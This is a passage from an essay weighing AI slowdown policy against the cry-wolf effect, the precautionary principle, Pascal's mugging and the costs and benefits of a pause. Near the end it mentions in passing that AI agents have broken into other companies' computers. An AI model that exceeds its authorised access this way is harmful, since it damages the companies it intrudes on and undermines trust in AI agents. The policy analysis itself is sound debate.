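A false alarm can also do harm later if it leads people to ignore the next warning. Tornado warnings in the United States are a good test because about three-quarters of them are false alarms and the share varies from place to place. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of severe storms and asked what they had done. People were less likely to protect themselves in counties with more false alarms, with the odds about 2 per cent lower for each extra percentage point. If 70 per cent of people respond to a warning in one county,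 about 66 per cent would respond in a similar county with a false-alarm ratio 10 points higher. The effect on taking shelter was stronger, with the odds about 39 per cent lower for the same 10-point difference.

This result is odd because nearly two-thirds of the people interviewed thought false alarms were very rare in their area, and their views on false alarms didn't predict what they did. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who haven't noticed them, and Trainor and colleagues advise caution. They also review work by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, who found more deaths and injuries from tornadoes in places with more false alarms. But four later surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states found little reason to fear that false alarms make the public complacent.

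An experiment avoids some of these problems because researchers control who hears the false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the experiment had 354 participants and that false alarms moderately affected whether they followed the advice. In a similar game described in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, recommendations to take precautions worked less well alone than forecasts that gave a probability, because false alarms discredited the recommendations more. Forecasts that included both kept most of the advantages of each.

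The cry-wolf effect therefore seems real but modest, at least for weather. Tornado warnings come from a single service and sometimes prove true within the hour, so these studies are only a rough guide to warnings about extinction. The studies do support including a probability in a warning. Mueller objects that warnings with probabilities are hard to refute, but a failed flat prediction of doom would probably do more damage to the credibility of the next warning.

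### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

Governments have adopted the precautionary principle in several forms. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which more than 170 countries accepted, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is fairly weak, since it rules out only one excuse for delay. Stronger versions require precautions whenever an activity might do harm, and require its proponents to prove that it is safe.

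The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including the precautions they demand. If a government keeps a new drug off the market because of possible side effects, patients may die for lack of it, but if it approves the drug, patients may die of the side effects. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice one of the risks and overlook the other.

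Critics of precaution often cite nuclear power. They say that fear of accidents stopped the building of American reactors and left the country dependent on fossil fuels, which have dangers of their own. Hansen and Tickner answer that money was the main reason. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors. Hansen and Tickner may be right about the cause, but Sunstein's objection still applies wherever fear does keep a reactor from replacing a coal plant.

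People can sometimes reduce both risks. In the 1970s, scientists found that the nitrites in bacon could form chemicals that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, which is often fatal. The US Department of Agriculture kept nitrites legal but required producers to use less and to add a form of vitamin C, which blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that cured meat now contains about a fifth as much nitrite as it did twenty years earlier, and that the smaller amount still protects against botulism.

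Sunstein prefers weighing costs against benefits, but he allows an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that such an exception, choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and could face an unacceptable outcome if they take it. The threat must also be realistic. AI might meet all of these conditions except the one about gains. People who expect AI to cure cancer care a great deal about the gains, so they can't use Gardiner's principle to decide whether to take the risk.

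### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Under the rule for acting on a warning, anyone could justify nearly any expense by imagining a large enough disaster. If the loss is a trillion instead of 100, the action that costs 2 is worth taking at any probability above four in a trillion. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven makes belief in God a good bet. In the story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but under the rule he can always make paying him worthwhile by threatening more people.

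One reply is that the probability should fall as the threat grows, since it is easier to say a bigger number than to carry out a bigger threat. Another is that paying the mugger might be just as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one, in which case r is zero. Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain level. This works in the mugger's case, but a society that ignored a thousand separate dangers, each with a chance of one in 10,000, would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of suffering at least one of them.

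The objection is a good one against anyone who defends a policy only by the size of the catastrophe. It has little force against most warnings about AI, because the sceptical forecasters' figure of 0.38 per cent by 2100 is about one in 260, and people routinely prepare for less likely dangers. Most supporters of a slowdown will therefore find it harder to show that a slowdown would reduce the risk.

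### What slowing AI would cost

McKenzie expects that a pause in AI training would delay new drugs and that patients would die as a result. In October 2023, Andreessen called deaths from slowing AI "a form of murder". Neither gives a figure, but we can work out what their claim would imply.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, delaying it by a year results in 600,000 more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 14,000. If AI will prevent half of all deaths, the delay results in 30 million more deaths and would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.36 percentage points. That is nearly the whole risk on the forecasters' estimate, and about 1/28 of the risk for someone who puts it at 10 per cent.

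This calculation counts only people alive now. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, and counting other benefits of AI would weaken it. McKenzie also assumes that a pause would stop medical research, but governments could restrict the largest general-purpose models without restricting specialised drug-design tools. New drugs also spend years in patient trials, which more capable AI can shorten only to a limited extent.

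A stronger objection from critics is that a slowdown would concentrate power. Somebody would have to license AI developers and track the chips, and would gain great influence over a very important technology by doing so. The programmer and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard argued in 2023 that strict licensing would leave the most capable models in the hands of a few companies and governments, who could then dominate everyone else. Advocates of a slowdown can answer that a race might concentrate power even more if the winner ends up with a system that nobody else can match. That is a fair reply, but it is as much a reason to strictly limit whoever does the licensing as it is to require licences.

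A slowdown could also increase the danger if only the careful companies took part, or if chips piled up during a pause and made progress very abrupt when it ended. A joint slowdown would avoid the first problem, but rivals, including the United States and China, would have to agree to it and have a way to detect cheating.

### What people could learn by waiting

The main argument for a slowdown is that the harm it does is temporary, while extinction is permanent. A cure that arrives a year late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards. But waiting is useful only if people learn something from it, as another set of made-up numbers shows. A company can build an advanced system that is worth 20 if safe and causes a loss of 100 if dangerous, and the chance of danger is 10 per cent. Waiting a year means a loss of 2 and gives researchers time to test the design. If the tests reveal a danger,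 the company doesn't build the system.

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Build now | 8 |
| Wait, with tests that find nothing | 6 |
| Wait, with tests that catch half of dangerous systems | 11 |
| Wait, with tests that catch every dangerous system | 16 |
| Never build | 0 |

Waiting is better than building now if the tests would catch more than a fifth of dangerous systems. A critic who doubts that anyone can study a system's safety before building it has a good reason to oppose a pause, even if the danger is real. With these numbers, a permanent ban is worse than building now, but it would be better if the chance of danger were 20 per cent.

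Advocates of a restriction often include a condition for ending it. In October 2025, Hinton and thousands of others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Positions in 2026 range from Christiano's wish for a pause, through Amodei's call for the leading companies to slow down together, to Lind's view that existing laws are enough, with some changes. Some of this disagreement is about the size of the danger, but much of it is about how well each remedy would work and how much harm it would do.

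China's birth policy shows how a temporary restriction can outlast its purpose. In 1980, the Communist Party told its members that pressure from population growth might ease in thirty years and that the country could then adopt a different policy. By the early 1990s, Chinese women were having too few children to replace the population, but the government kept the policy for another two decades. By then it employed a large bureaucracy to enforce birth limits and collected fines from families who broke them. A temporary limit on AI could also last too long, so it would be safer for the limit to expire on a fixed date unless legislators voted to renew it.

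### Which remedies to distrust

In the 1960s, a person who feared famine could have supported wheat breeding or compulsory sterilisation. New wheat would have been useful even if no famine had been coming, because it made food cheaper, and farmers could go back to their old seed if they disliked it. Sterilisation was useful only if the theory behind it was correct, and most people who underwent it could never reverse it. It also fell mainly on poor people, who had little say in the decision.

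The officials who ran the Indian campaign also counted the wrong thing. Their aim was to prevent hunger, but they counted sterilisations because that was easy, and rewarded staff for reaching a quota. A government could make the same mistake with AI if it counted licences issued or models blocked without checking whether either made an accident less likely.

By these standards, some responses to the fear of AI are much easier to support than others. Better security at AI companies and mandatory accident reporting would be worth having even if the chance of extinction were zero, since AI agents have already broken into other companies' computers. A pause is harder to judge, because it has greater drawbacks and its value depends on what researchers could learn in the meantime. Yudkowsky's proposal to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike is the riskiest, because an attack on a nuclear-armed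 country could start a war. Even someone who agrees with him about the danger could reject it for that reason.
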